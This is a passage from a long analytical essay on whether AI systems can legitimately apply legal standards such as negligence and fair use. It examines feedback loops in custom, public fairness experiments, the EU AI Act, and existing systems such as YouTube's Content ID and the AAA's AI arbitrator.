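The comparison between arbitration and learned standards fails in two ways. Arbitration moves an existing dispute somewhere private, whereas an AI that follows a learned standard may prevent the dispute. If it discloses a shareholding and the client is content, there is no case for the courts to hear, because nobody was wronged. And unlike an arbitration clause, a model's answer doesn't stop anyone from suing.

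In other respects, learned standards could have a larger effect than arbitration. Arbitration clauses bind only people who have agreed to a contract, while a driver and an injured pedestrian who have never met could both consult a model. An arbitrator may accept a new argument in one case, but a widely used model may apply the same reading everywhere until someone updates it. An AI arbitrator would be much closer to Gilles's thought experiment than an assistant that only checks its own plans would be.

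### When a forecast becomes the custom

In *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, describes a driver who notices that the car behind seems to be driving itself. The driver can make it stay close or leave a gap by varying how quickly he speeds up. Cuéllar uses the example to argue that people and AI systems already shape each other's behaviour.

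This could affect negligence law through a feedback loop, though the effect is inferred rather than measured. Suppose the software in most cars keeps a following distance it has learned to treat as reasonable, and drivers get used to it. After a crash, how much care people usually take is likely to influence the jury, as it did the participants in Jaeger's experiments. The verdict then becomes training data for the next model, where it looks like independent support for the software's original distance.

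Small changes could add up. In an invented example, drivers left to themselves keep a gap of 3 seconds, and each new version of the software keeps 0.2 seconds more than the current average, to protect its owner from liability. If a share s of drivers follow the software and the rest stay at 3 seconds, the average gap eventually settles at

3 + 0.2s / (1 − s)

If half the drivers follow the software, the average gap settles at 3.2 seconds. If 90 per cent follow it, the average settles at 4.8, and if everyone does, the gap keeps growing. Drivers who still use their own judgment limit the drift. But when the average is 4.8 seconds, a driver who keeps a gap of 3 may look careless, although no court or legislature ever decided that 3 seconds was too short. The gap could also shrink over time if each version of the software kept slightly less than the average to save time.

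Courts can break the loop by finding that the common practice is itself careless. But they can do this only if somebody sues, and an injured person is less likely to sue if every model classifies the other driver's behavior as reasonable. Cuéllar argues that common law doctrines allow courts to consider the erosion of human knowledge. A judge who did so might give less weight to a custom that began with software.

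### Whether fewer cases could be enough

A fall in the number of cases can also mean that the law is working well. Kaplow notes that a clear rule can lead countless people to comply at very low cost, so a law may govern much conduct and still produce few reported decisions. Landes and Posner likewise expect litigation to fall as precedents accumulate. But litigation would also fall if people had stopped questioning a model's answers, and we can't tell from the number of cases which has happened. One way to find out would be to have judges decide a random sample of settled disputes, without changing the settlements, and compare their answers with the model's.

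Courts might also manage with fewer decisions if someone chose the cases well. In the earlier example, 20 decisions a year would keep the stock at 2,000 if each was worth five ordinary ones. Landes and Posner thought it might be impossible to predict which cases would become important precedents, so they considered a general subsidy for litigation more practical than one for selected cases. A model that compared thousands of disputes might identify unsettled questions to send to court, which would make a selective subsidy easier to run.

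Someone would still have to pay for the litigation, because telling two parties that their dispute would make a useful precedent gives them no new reason to fund it. The model would also have to identify when the law is unsettled, and a developer can't assume it will. Kaplow mentions an alternative, anticipatory adjudication, in which someone asks for a legal decision before acting. An AI system's owner could use it to resolve an open question before anyone got hurt.

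Legislatures and agencies can change the law without waiting for a lawsuit. As Kaplow points out, tax rules hardly change more slowly than negligence law. But a new statute often makes more work for courts. Landes and Posner observe that it can make precedents about the old wording obsolete, while there are no precedents yet on its own general wording. The Investment Advisers Act was such a statute, and it took a lawsuit to settle whether it covered scalping.

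## Whether people have reason to accept a standard applied by machine

The newsletter publisher in the advisers' case had to accept the Supreme Court's decision even if it thought the Court had misread the Act. Philosophers call an authority legitimate when people have good reason to accept its decisions, including ones they think are mistaken. Being right is not enough to make an authority legitimate. A retired judge who reads the papers in a quarrel between neighbours may work out exactly who owes what, but the judge's conclusion doesn't oblige them to pay.

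A court can claim democratic legitimacy because elected lawmakers wrote the statutes it applies and can change them. It can also claim a fair procedure, because both sides get a hearing before an impartial judge who explains the result. Finally, its judges are answerable because they sign their names to their decisions and a higher court can reverse them.

People's trust in a court may not match how well it decides. Experiments can measure that trust, but judging whether the court deserves it requires argument.

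An AI system that only guides its own conduct needs little legitimacy, because its answers bind nobody else. Legitimacy is mainly a problem for the broad claim that a learned standard could decide people's disputes.

### From public decisions to a private model

Nay prefers law to developers' own ethics largely because law comes from democratic institutions. It is not obvious that a model inherits this advantage from the decisions used to train it.

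Suppose a state hires a company to build a model that decides negligence claims. The company trains the model on public decisions, made under law that the legislature could have changed. But the company chooses which courts and years to include, how to label the results, and which reading of "reasonable care" to follow. As the railway example showed, the choice of reading can decide who wins, and here no legislature or court would have made that choice.

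Someone who writes a legal textbook also selects and interprets public decisions. Lawyers may rely on the book every day, but a judge who thinks it is wrong can ignore it, because the authority stays with the decisions. A model that gives advice is in the same position. Once the model's answers bind people, the company's selection and interpretation have an authority that the courts never gave them.

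It is fair to object that judges also choose methods of interpretation, and that US federal judges are not elected. But a judge's choice appears in a published opinion, affects one case at first, and can be challenged on appeal. The company's choice would apply to every case at once, and the company might treat it as a trade secret.

A public body could make these choices instead. It could publish the proposed data and method, invite objections, and answer them, as the SEC did with its draft guidance for advisers. That would restore much of the democratic link, though officials would still be approving a set of numbers that nobody can interpret. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that laws must be public, clear and fairly stable, among other things. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, explains such requirements as a way of respecting people's ability to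 reason about what to do. A published model would not be clear in Fuller's sense, but people could at least ask it questions before acting.

### Taking part in the decision

People take part in an election by voting and in a contract by bargaining. Fuller thought that a party takes part in adjudication by "presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in his favor". On this view, a hearing at which nobody weighs the arguments is not really adjudication. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, infer that if machines cannot respond to reasons, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms.

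How much this counts against a learned standard depends on the model. In the advisers' case, the publisher relied partly on the wording of an earlier statute. A model that takes in only a description of the facts cannot take that argument into account. A language model can take in both sides' briefs and respond to them. A researcher can test whether the arguments make any difference by removing a good argument from one side's brief in close cases and seeing whether the result ever changes.

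A litigant may accept that a precedent covers the case but argue that the court should overrule it. A model built to follow past decisions has to reject that argument, however good it is, unless someone has given it authority to change the law. Nay wants to keep that authority for human institutions. Litigants would then be heard on how the standard applies to them but not on whether it should be kept.

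Some defenders of AI judges think only the result matters. The law professor Eugene Volokh proposes accepting an AI judge if its opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas replies that people often care how a decision is made. For example, someone choosing a partner has reason to choose personally, even if a parent would choose better. Tasioulas suggests that fully respecting people's capacity to reason may require a judge who also has it. He argues that AI systems lack this capacity because they cannot step back from a goal and ask whether it is worth pursuing.

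That premise about AI is contested and hard to test. The comparison with choosing a partner is also weak, because litigants don't decide their own cases in a human court either. Chen and colleagues take a more modest argument from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that law should treat people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. This doesn't obviously require a human judge, but what people say must be able to affect the outcome.

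### Reasons that a losing party can challenge

The SEC could appeal in the advisers' case because the trial judge had explained how he read "fraud or deceit". If he had announced only a 62 per cent probability that the firm had done nothing wrong, the SEC could have disputed the number but not identified the mistake behind it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) bases rights to an explanation on this need to contest decisions.

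A language model can easily write an opinion, but the opinion may not explain why the model reached its result. These models produce text piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before. If the model states the result first, the reasons that follow cannot have produced it. If the reasons come first, they can influence the result, but so can a detail the opinion never mentions, such as the litigant's address.

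Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that a model can argue respectably for opposite answers to the same question. A party who lost on one run might have won on the next, and the reasons given would have looked equally good either way.

Chen and colleagues point out that understanding an algorithm's decision often means knowing how it would change if the facts did. Changing one fact at a time can show whether the facts cited in a model's opinion actually affect its decision. Judges' stated reasons may also be incomplete, but nobody can rerun a judge's decision to test them. A model could therefore be easier to examine than a judge, if litigants or someone acting for them can get access to it.

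An appeals court usually asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons support the result in law. It does not have to know what the judge was thinking, and it could review a model's opinion in the same way. But people also use published reasons to plan. If the stated reason for a ruling against someone is a hidden shareholding, but something else drove the model's answer, an adviser who reads the opinion and discloses everything could still lose.

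An appeal also needs a reviewer who might see the case differently, as the Supreme Court did in the advisers' case. A second copy of the trial model would probably repeat the first one's mistake.

### What jurors add

Juries normally give no reasons, yet people accept their verdicts. This is partly because jurors are ordinary members of the public who must live under the same standard as the parties, and who have heard the evidence and argued about it with one another.

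Sheppard argues that replacing jurors with a machine would eliminate a long-valued form of participatory and deliberative democracy, whichever reading of reasonable care the developer chose. Sheppard calls this a fixed cost because better technology may make a program cheaper and closer to existing law but cannot restore the jurors' role. To show that technology is not the only obstacle to automation, Sheppard imagines settling every lawsuit by spinning a wheel of fortune. Courts could install the wheels now at little expense, but people's values stop them from doing so.

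A developer could survey a thousand people about what counts as reasonable care and train a model on their answers. This would draw on many more opinions than a jury of twelve. But the people surveyed would not have heard the witnesses, tried to persuade anyone who disagreed, or had a vote on the case.

The argument has limited reach. It does not apply to judges who sit without a jury, which is how most countries decide negligence claims, and most American claims settle before a jury hears them. It is strongest in cases that a community's own sense of what is careless would otherwise have decided.

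### Someone who has to answer for the decision

Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that automation moves responsibility from judges, lawyers and regulators to the people who write the software. One example is a traffic camera that fines a driver and takes the money from the driver's bank account, with no appeal. This keeps officials' prejudice out of the fine, but it also means that no official has to defend it. Pasquale therefore wants a person to be responsible for every automated legal judgment and required to explain it in words. Pasquale asks for less when the stakes are low, and would accept a chatbot issuing fishing licences.

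When a court relies on a company's model, it can easily happen that neither institution answers for the result. A litigant who lost because of the model might complain to the court, which would refer the complaint to the company, which might reply that the model met the terms of its contract. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* recounts a case, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it, though checking should have been somebody's job.

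One response is to give everyone a right to a human decision. Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a more limited step in 2016, when it held that an algorithm's risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

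Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to reason about individuals, and harm to others. He concludes that none justifies a general right. People already help build and run automated systems, so Huq thinks the dispute is about when they should be involved.

Huq instead bases the limits on what the technology can do. Machine decisions suit matters that arise in large numbers and have enough past data for good predictions. These criteria cover welfare claims and the predictions involved in bail and sentencing, but exclude many of the issues that civil and criminal trials resolve. Within those limits, Huq would give people a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

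Predictions are well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted. If a well-calibrated program gives each of 100 released defendants a 20 per cent risk of missing court, about 20 of them should miss it. A developer can check bail predictions against whether defendants appear, but could calibrate a model of a standard such as fraud only against what courts have decided. A litigant who thought those decisions unjust would therefore gain little from a right to well-calibrated predictions.

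### Codified and equitable justice

The law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish two ideals of justice. Codified justice applies standardised rules to everyone alike, while equitable justice allows moral judgment about the particular case. Tasioulas quotes their view that AI adjudication's main strengths are efficiency and uniformity, the hallmarks of codified justice.

The choice of ideal affects how to read the car accident experiment, in which GPT-5 followed the intended law every time and the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did far better by the codified ideal, but whether it did better by the equitable ideal depends on why the judges departed from the law. A judge who avoided the damages cap because it seemed unjust may have been exercising equity, while one who misread the facts had made a mistake.

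Philosophers have long disagreed about whether courts should make such exceptions. Tasioulas, who thinks they should, quotes Kant's description of equity as "a mute divinity that must not be heard". Rules can also allow some mercy themselves. Sentencing guidelines may reduce the penalty for an offender who repents, and a machine could apply that rule to everyone. Injustices that no one foresaw when writing the rules are harder to handle. A developer could tell a language model to make exceptions for them, but somebody would need the authority to give that instruction.

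Heavy use of AI could also change what people expect from courts. Tasioulas warns that it may favour some styles of legal reasoning over others, and that people may become alienated from a legal system in which they no longer have a valuable role. Lawyers who rarely had to decide anything might lose the skill to criticise the machine. No one has yet measured these predicted effects in a working court.

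### What people see as fair

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on whether Americans regard AI judges as fair. Perceptions matter in practice, since earlier research suggests that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair.

In the first experiment, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read about one of three cases. In these, a man sought a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery. The man always lost, but the researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was reached. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

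The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail case and recruited 5,086 people.

| Change | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Smith gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| People can follow how the decision was reached | +0.305 | +0.295 |

These effects are all statistically significant but modest. In the second experiment, the type of judge and whether there was a hearing together accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. In the first, the type of case mattered more than the type of judge. People rated the refund procedure more than a point lower than the bail procedure when a human decided both.

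Participants gave higher fairness ratings when an algorithm offered a hearing, and the experiments found no significant difference between this effect and that of a hearing before a human. In the second experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised ratings by 0.582, almost exactly as much as using an algorithm lowered them (0.578). An AI judge that offered both would therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, but would still be rated more than half a point below a human judge who offered both.

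Chen and colleagues then tried to find out why people preferred the human. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3 per cent. The judge's understanding of Smith's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and Smith's chance to speak for only 2 per cent. If this is right, better evidence of accuracy could shrink the gap. But the estimates depend on a strong assumption that the researchers could not verify. Participants rated fairness before answering the other questions, so someone who had just called the procedure unfair may have marked down the algorithm's accuracy to match.

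These experiments did not test written legal reasons. In the understandable version, participants learned that the decision followed a flowchart, so that anyone could see how much each factor counted. The participants also did not rate decisions in which they had lost their own case.

Later work has focused on combinations of human and machine. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. They compared a human, an algorithm, and a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. The fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation, even minimally, though the effect varied by group: the gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*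 (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), which reports a smaller experiment with 264 participants, likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but saw little difference between human judges and human–AI combinations.

The larger study warns of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes people accept a flawed algorithm. If a judge signs each recommendation after a ten-second glance, the public may regard the procedure as fair although the judge would miss most errors. Such oversight raises the procedure's perceived legitimacy but barely changes its deserved legitimacy.

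People can also reject a machine that works better than human judgment. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under community pressure, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and returned to human judgment, which found them far less often. *Robophobia* argues that bias against non-human decision-makers can harm the people who hold it. A low fairness rating may therefore reflect a real defect in an AI judge or only prejudice against it, and we cannot tell which from the rating alone.

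### The courts people actually have

Without a machine, many people still would not get a careful judge with plenty of time. In the US asylum system, which allocated applications to judges at random, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, according to a study Tasioulas cites. If the two judges received similar mixes of cases, at least 83 of every 100 applicants would have won before the second judge and lost before the first. An applicant who loses in such a system has a strong complaint about the procedure, even after a full hearing and a written decision.

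Courts are also slow, and many people never reach one. Tasioulas, citing a 2019 book by Richard Susskind, gives backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and reports that only 46 per cent of the world's population lived under the protection of the law. Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy (2020), in *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?*, point out that judges have implicit biases like everyone else, and that efforts to curb them may not work under heavy caseloads. They see more promise in moving proceedings online, which could hide visible signs of a litigant's identity while leaving a human to decide.

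Volokh answers critics that an AI judge need only be as fair as human judges. That is the right comparison, but it has to include everything a human court provides. A model that treated every asylum applicant the same way would stop outcomes from depending on which judge hears the case, but it could still be consistently wrong. It could also be biased. *JustEva* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing language models on legal judgments, reports significant fairness deficiencies in the models it tested.

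The case for accepting a machine's standard is strongest when the alternative is no decision at all. A tenant who is owed a $400 deposit and can't afford to take a day off work may reasonably prefer a machine's answer this week to never getting a hearing. If the tenant freely agrees to accept the answer, that agreement supplies some of the legitimacy the machine lacks. But Fiss's worry about settlements applies here too, since people who agree only because they can't afford to go to court have not chosen very freely. The landlord also has to accept the result, and may not have agreed to do so.

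### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. Similar systems used in arbitration and other private dispute resolution are also high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for possible bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties regulate a private developer's choices but do not transfer those choices to a public body.

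The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk systems, including one that drafts decisions in small claims and one that analyses the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply. It excludes programs that transcribe hearings or only search a database by keyword. A learned standard that proposed a result to a judge would clearly count as high-risk. The category does not cover a company's AI agent that uses the standard only to check its own conduct.

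*Recital 61* of the Act says that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain an EU law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but they do not create duties on their own. Other laws may also be obstacles to a fully automated court. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* argues that using AI in courts can challenge basic elements of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

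The high-risk rules are not yet in force for courts. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026) reports. The EU published the amendment on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that developers need to show compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new date for courts as 2 December 2027.

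Even then, whether a human really decides will depend on how judges work. A judge who signs a machine's draft without reading it will formally have made the final decision, as will one who reads the file and rewrites the draft. The 2026 experiments suggest that the public may regard both as fair, so a court that wants to know whether its judges are really deciding will have to check how often they change the drafts, and why.

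## Standards applied by software today, and the routes back to court

Software already applies legal standards, or rough substitutes for them, to far more disputes than any court hears. The biggest example is YouTube, where a program makes billions of copyright claims a year. Other programs draft arbitration awards, forecast how a court would classify a worker, and test whether a self-driving car brakes as soon as a careful person would. These programs differ in how much they draw on past legal decisions, from heavily to not at all, and in how easily someone who disagrees with a result can get a person to review it.

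### Copyright claims on YouTube

US copyright law lets people use parts of other people's work without permission if the use is fair. Fair use is a standard, which courts apply by considering what the user did with the work, what kind of work it was, how much the user took, and how the use affects the market for the original.

Content ID, YouTube's automated system, considers none of this. Record labels, film studios and other approved rights holders supply reference recordings, and the system compares a digital fingerprint of each one with every upload. When it finds a match, it makes a claim and blocks the video, tracks its audience or collects its advertising money, depending on what the rights holder chose in advance. In effect, it applies a rule that a match counts against the uploader unless the uploader objects.

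An objection goes first to the rights holder that made the claim, which has 30 days to drop the claim or uphold it. If the rights holder upholds it, the uploader can appeal. The rights holder then has seven days to drop the claim or send YouTube a formal removal request. If YouTube removes the video, the uploader can file a counter notification, which is a legal request to restore it. If YouTube accepts the counter notification, it restores the video unless the rights holder shows within 10 business days that it has started legal action. YouTube says it cannot settle questions such as ownership because it is "not a court of law". So no neutral person decides whether the use was fair until somebody sues.

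In 2025 Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 0.51 per cent of them, about 12.8 million, and won 67.42 per cent of the disputes. Those who appealed won 75 per cent of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rights holder had to sue or drop the claim, and fewer than 1 per cent of those led to a lawsuit, which is less than one lawsuit for every 23 million claims made.

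YouTube's figures for claims made in the second half of 2023 show where people stopped.

| Stage | Number | Per million claims |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 | 1,000,000 |
| Objections (disputes and direct appeals) | 4,274,678 | 4,207 |
| Appeals | 179,008 | 176 |
| Removals after a failed appeal | 13,486 | 13 |
| Counter notifications | 2,996 | 3 |

Rights holders rejected 1.4 million disputes in that period, and uploaders did not appeal 94 per cent of those rejections. About three-quarters of the counter notifications YouTube received after removals of all kinds never reached the other side, because YouTube refused to forward those that lacked required details or did not explain the uploader's right to use the material.

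### What coding fair use would do to it

Burk, in *Algorithmic Fair Use*, asks what would happen if enforcement software did take fair use into account. A programmer would have to make choices that the statute leaves open, such as which market to measure and how much weight to give the length of a clip. Training a model on past fair use judgments avoids writing those choices down, but Burk argues that such a model only detects patterns that correlated with findings of fair use in whatever data somebody collected. The law also changes, and Burk expects updates to make things worse, because each one alters the software in ways its designers did not plan.

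Burk worries most that people will come to treat the software's version as the law. The best evidence for this is what happened to the guidelines for photocopying in schools that educators and publishers agreed on when Congress was revising the copyright statute in 1976. A teacher could copy a complete poem of under 250 words, for example, or an article of under 2,500. Congress never enacted the guidelines, and the statute probably allowed more. But employers told teachers to stay within them, copyright owners cited them in lawsuits as the limit of fair use, and some judges adopted them.

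Burk also quotes Tony Zhou, who made video essays about film. Zhou spent about a week uploading test clips to learn which ones YouTube's system flagged. He said that nearly every stylistic decision on the channel, including clip length and editing rhythm, came from working around the system.

The photocopying story supports Burk's prediction that courts as well as users would adopt a convenient substitute. It also suggests that judges can limit the damage by refusing to treat a safe minimum as the boundary, which is what caused the trouble. In Zhou's story, Content ID changed the films without containing any version of fair use, so leaving a standard out of the software can change behaviour too. Burk accepts this and thinks fair use will suffer whether or not programmers try to include it.

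Burk's stronger claim, that fair use cannot be automated at all, relies on the technology of 2019. A current language model can read a video's transcript and argue about all four fair use factors. The problem with the guidelines would remain, because teachers and judges would have the same reasons to accept a quick answer.

Courts have only briefly addressed whether software can consider fair use. In a case about a 29-second video of a baby dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held that rights holders must consider fair use before demanding a removal. Its 2015 opinion added that computer algorithms seemed a valid way to do this, but the judges withdrew that passage the following year. The duty may not affect most Content ID claims, because it applies to removal demands, and rights holders chose to collect advertising money on more than 90 per cent of claims in 2025.

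### A machine's draft in construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private dispute-resolution organization, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. At launch it covered only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents, without live witnesses, and both sides had to agree to use it. The AAA said it would extend the tool to other industries and higher-value claims (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

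The parties submit their claims and evidence to the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which summarises them, and each party checks that the summary is right. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and issues the final award. The parties never see the draft, as the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* describes the product as a supervised workflow and "not a robot judge".

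The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. This is fairly close to what Nay proposes, except that the material comes from private arbitrators. Courts usually don't correct an arbitrator's mistakes of law, so the training data could contain a misreading shared by several arbitrators and no appeal decision that corrects it. The awards may also lack reasons. Nancy Greenwald, commenting on the website of ACR-GNY, a dispute resolution association in New York, noted that awards rarely include detailed findings of fact and conclusions of law. If the AAA's awards lacked them, the model had little more than results to learn from.

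In early tests, disputes ended 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. Those figures do not cover how often the human arbitrator changes the draft, which a party deciding whether to opt in would also want to know.

### Employee or contractor?

Casey and Niblett suggested that a machine could learn the line between employees and independent contractors from judges' decisions. Niblett had already co-founded Blue J, a Toronto company that built a tool to do this for Canadian tax law.

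The legal test, set out by the Supreme Court of Canada in *Sagaz* (2001), is whether the worker is in business on their own account. The court listed factors such as who controls the work, who owns the equipment and who bears the risk of loss, but said that no formula fixes their weight. Users of Blue J's tool answered questions about the working relationship, and a model trained on decided cases then returned a probability and similar cases.

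The company advertised accuracy above 90 per cent, but that figure means little without a baseline. The forecast was not binding, so a worker who disliked it could still ask the Canada Revenue Agency for a ruling and take that ruling to the Tax Court.

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), offers a tool for a similar question that does not learn from data. Officials wrote its questions and decision rules from their reading of the case law. For example, HMRC assumed that any such contract obliges one side to work and the other to pay, so the tool did not test this condition of employment separately. Critics objected that the condition is often disputed in tribunals. This is the kind of choice Burk had in mind, and it matters because HMRC says it will stand by the tool's answer if the user's information is accurate, which gives most users little reason to look for another answer.

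### A careful driver in numbers

Regulators need a way to decide whether an automated car drives well enough. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets an open-ended standard, requiring safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, defines such a driver's performance in numbers.

Suppose another car cuts in ahead. The regulation's model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach full braking force. The automated system must avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the model driver uses up 11.5 metres of it before touching the brake:

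10 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 11.5 metres

If the reaction time were 0.5 seconds instead of 0.75, the figure would be 9 metres, and the regulation would require cars to avoid some collisions that it now excuses. Engineers took the numbers from measurements of human drivers, not from judgments about careless ones. A later version of the regulation added a second model, in which the driver can start braking gently earlier, so whether a collision after a particular cut-in is excused can depend on which model the tester uses.

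Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the road. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. The comparison is demanding because few real drivers are always attentive, but Waymo designed both the software and the standard it was measured against.

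An approval authority can refuse to approve a car that fails its test. Someone injured by an approved car can still sue, and in most American states a manufacturer can be negligent even if it met a government safety standard. A jury could decide that a careful driver would have slowed down before the other car moved.

Only Blue J's tool learned from court decisions. The AAA's system learned from past private decisions. Content ID, the HMRC tool and the driver models are used in place of a standard that somebody else would have to apply if a dispute went further. Their record is therefore weak evidence about whether a machine can learn a standard well. It is better evidence about what happens to people who disagree with a machine, and Content ID has by far the most data on that.

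### What a low dispute rate can prove

A dispute rate of 0.51 per cent does not by itself show that a system is nearly always right. YouTube does not draw that conclusion, but it says its process offers "real recourse" to uploaders who believe they have the right to use the material.

Rights holders abandoned about 8.7 million claims in 2025 after a dispute, or 0.35 per cent of all claims. The error rate would be near that figure if every uploader with a good objection had disputed and every abandoned claim was wrong. If undisputed claims were as weak as disputed ones, about 1.7 billion claims would have been wrong. Neither assumption is believable, and the dispute figures are not enough to work out where the error rate falls between these two estimates.

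Uploaders have good reasons to let a wrong claim stand. If a video earns $10 and a dispute succeeds two times in three, disputing brings in less than $7 on average for perhaps an hour's work. An uploader who keeps fighting also risks a copyright strike, a penalty that can eventually lead to the loss of their channel. When YouTube released similar figures in 2021, EFF, a digital rights group, replied that users lack the time and money to lobby for a better system and have nowhere else to go.

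A researcher can get round this by uploading material whose legal status is already known. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) did so with music in a preliminary draft, *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*. They found the matching technology generally accurate, but Content ID still flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because rights holders had supplied incomplete or unverified information. For example, YouTube does not ask them when a copyright expires.

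The share of all claims that are wrong can still be far below half. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 uploads, 950 use protected music and 50 use music that is free to all. If Content ID flags 90 per cent of the first group and half of the second, it makes 855 correct claims and 25 wrong ones, an error rate of just under 3 per cent. That would still be more than five times the share of claims that anyone disputes. The audit tested who owned the music, so it leaves out every video that used protected music fairly.

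The success rate is also hard to interpret, because a rights holder that ignores a dispute for 30 days loses it, whatever the merits. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study by Berkowitz of 29 claims, of which the rights holder expressly dropped 8 and let the other 21 lapse. Some of those 21 may have been good claims that were not worth an employee's time.

A good objection can also fail. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes how Samantha Shokin recorded a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. A company that posts AI-generated videos to YouTube in bulk claimed the recording as its own, apparently through a removal request rather than Content ID. YouTube took the video down and rejected both of Shokin's appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of a reporter's email. In the statistics, the two rejected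 appeals would look like correct decisions by the system.

The scarcity of lawsuits is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the parties have resolved their disputes or that neither can afford to go to court. Either way, judges rarely rule on how fair use applies to an ordinary video. Geddes (2020) argues in *How Digital Platforms Sustain Technofeudalism* that this moves the power to adjudicate from courts to companies.

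A random check would be far more informative than the disputes. If copyright lawyers reviewed 1,000 undisputed claims chosen at random and found 30 wrong, YouTube would know that about 3 per cent of undisputed claims were wrong, give or take one percentage point. YouTube cannot estimate that rate from the 12.8 million disputes, because people decide for themselves whether to file one.

### When a person signs the result

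The AAA assigns a human arbitrator to every case, so nobody has to complain to get one. Steven Skulnik, another commenter on the ACR-GNY page, wrote that "the diligence of the human is crucial", but the parties receive an award with an arbitrator's name on it and cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or barely read it.

Evidence from criminal courts gives some reassurance that people do not automatically defer to a machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override computer-generated risk scores, and that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. But a risk score is one number about one aspect of a case, and a judge still has to write the decision. An arbitrator who receives a finished award can simply sign it, which probably makes deference more tempting. Overrides also do not always improve decisions, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi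 find little evidence about when they make decisions better or worse.

If the AAA reported that its arbitrators changed the result in 2 per cent of cases, that could mean that the drafts were excellent or that the arbitrators were inattentive. The AAA could find out which by giving arbitrators practice cases with deliberate mistakes in the drafts. An arbitrator who caught only 3 mistakes out of 20, rather than 18, would be mostly signing the drafts without reviewing them.

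### Going to court afterwards

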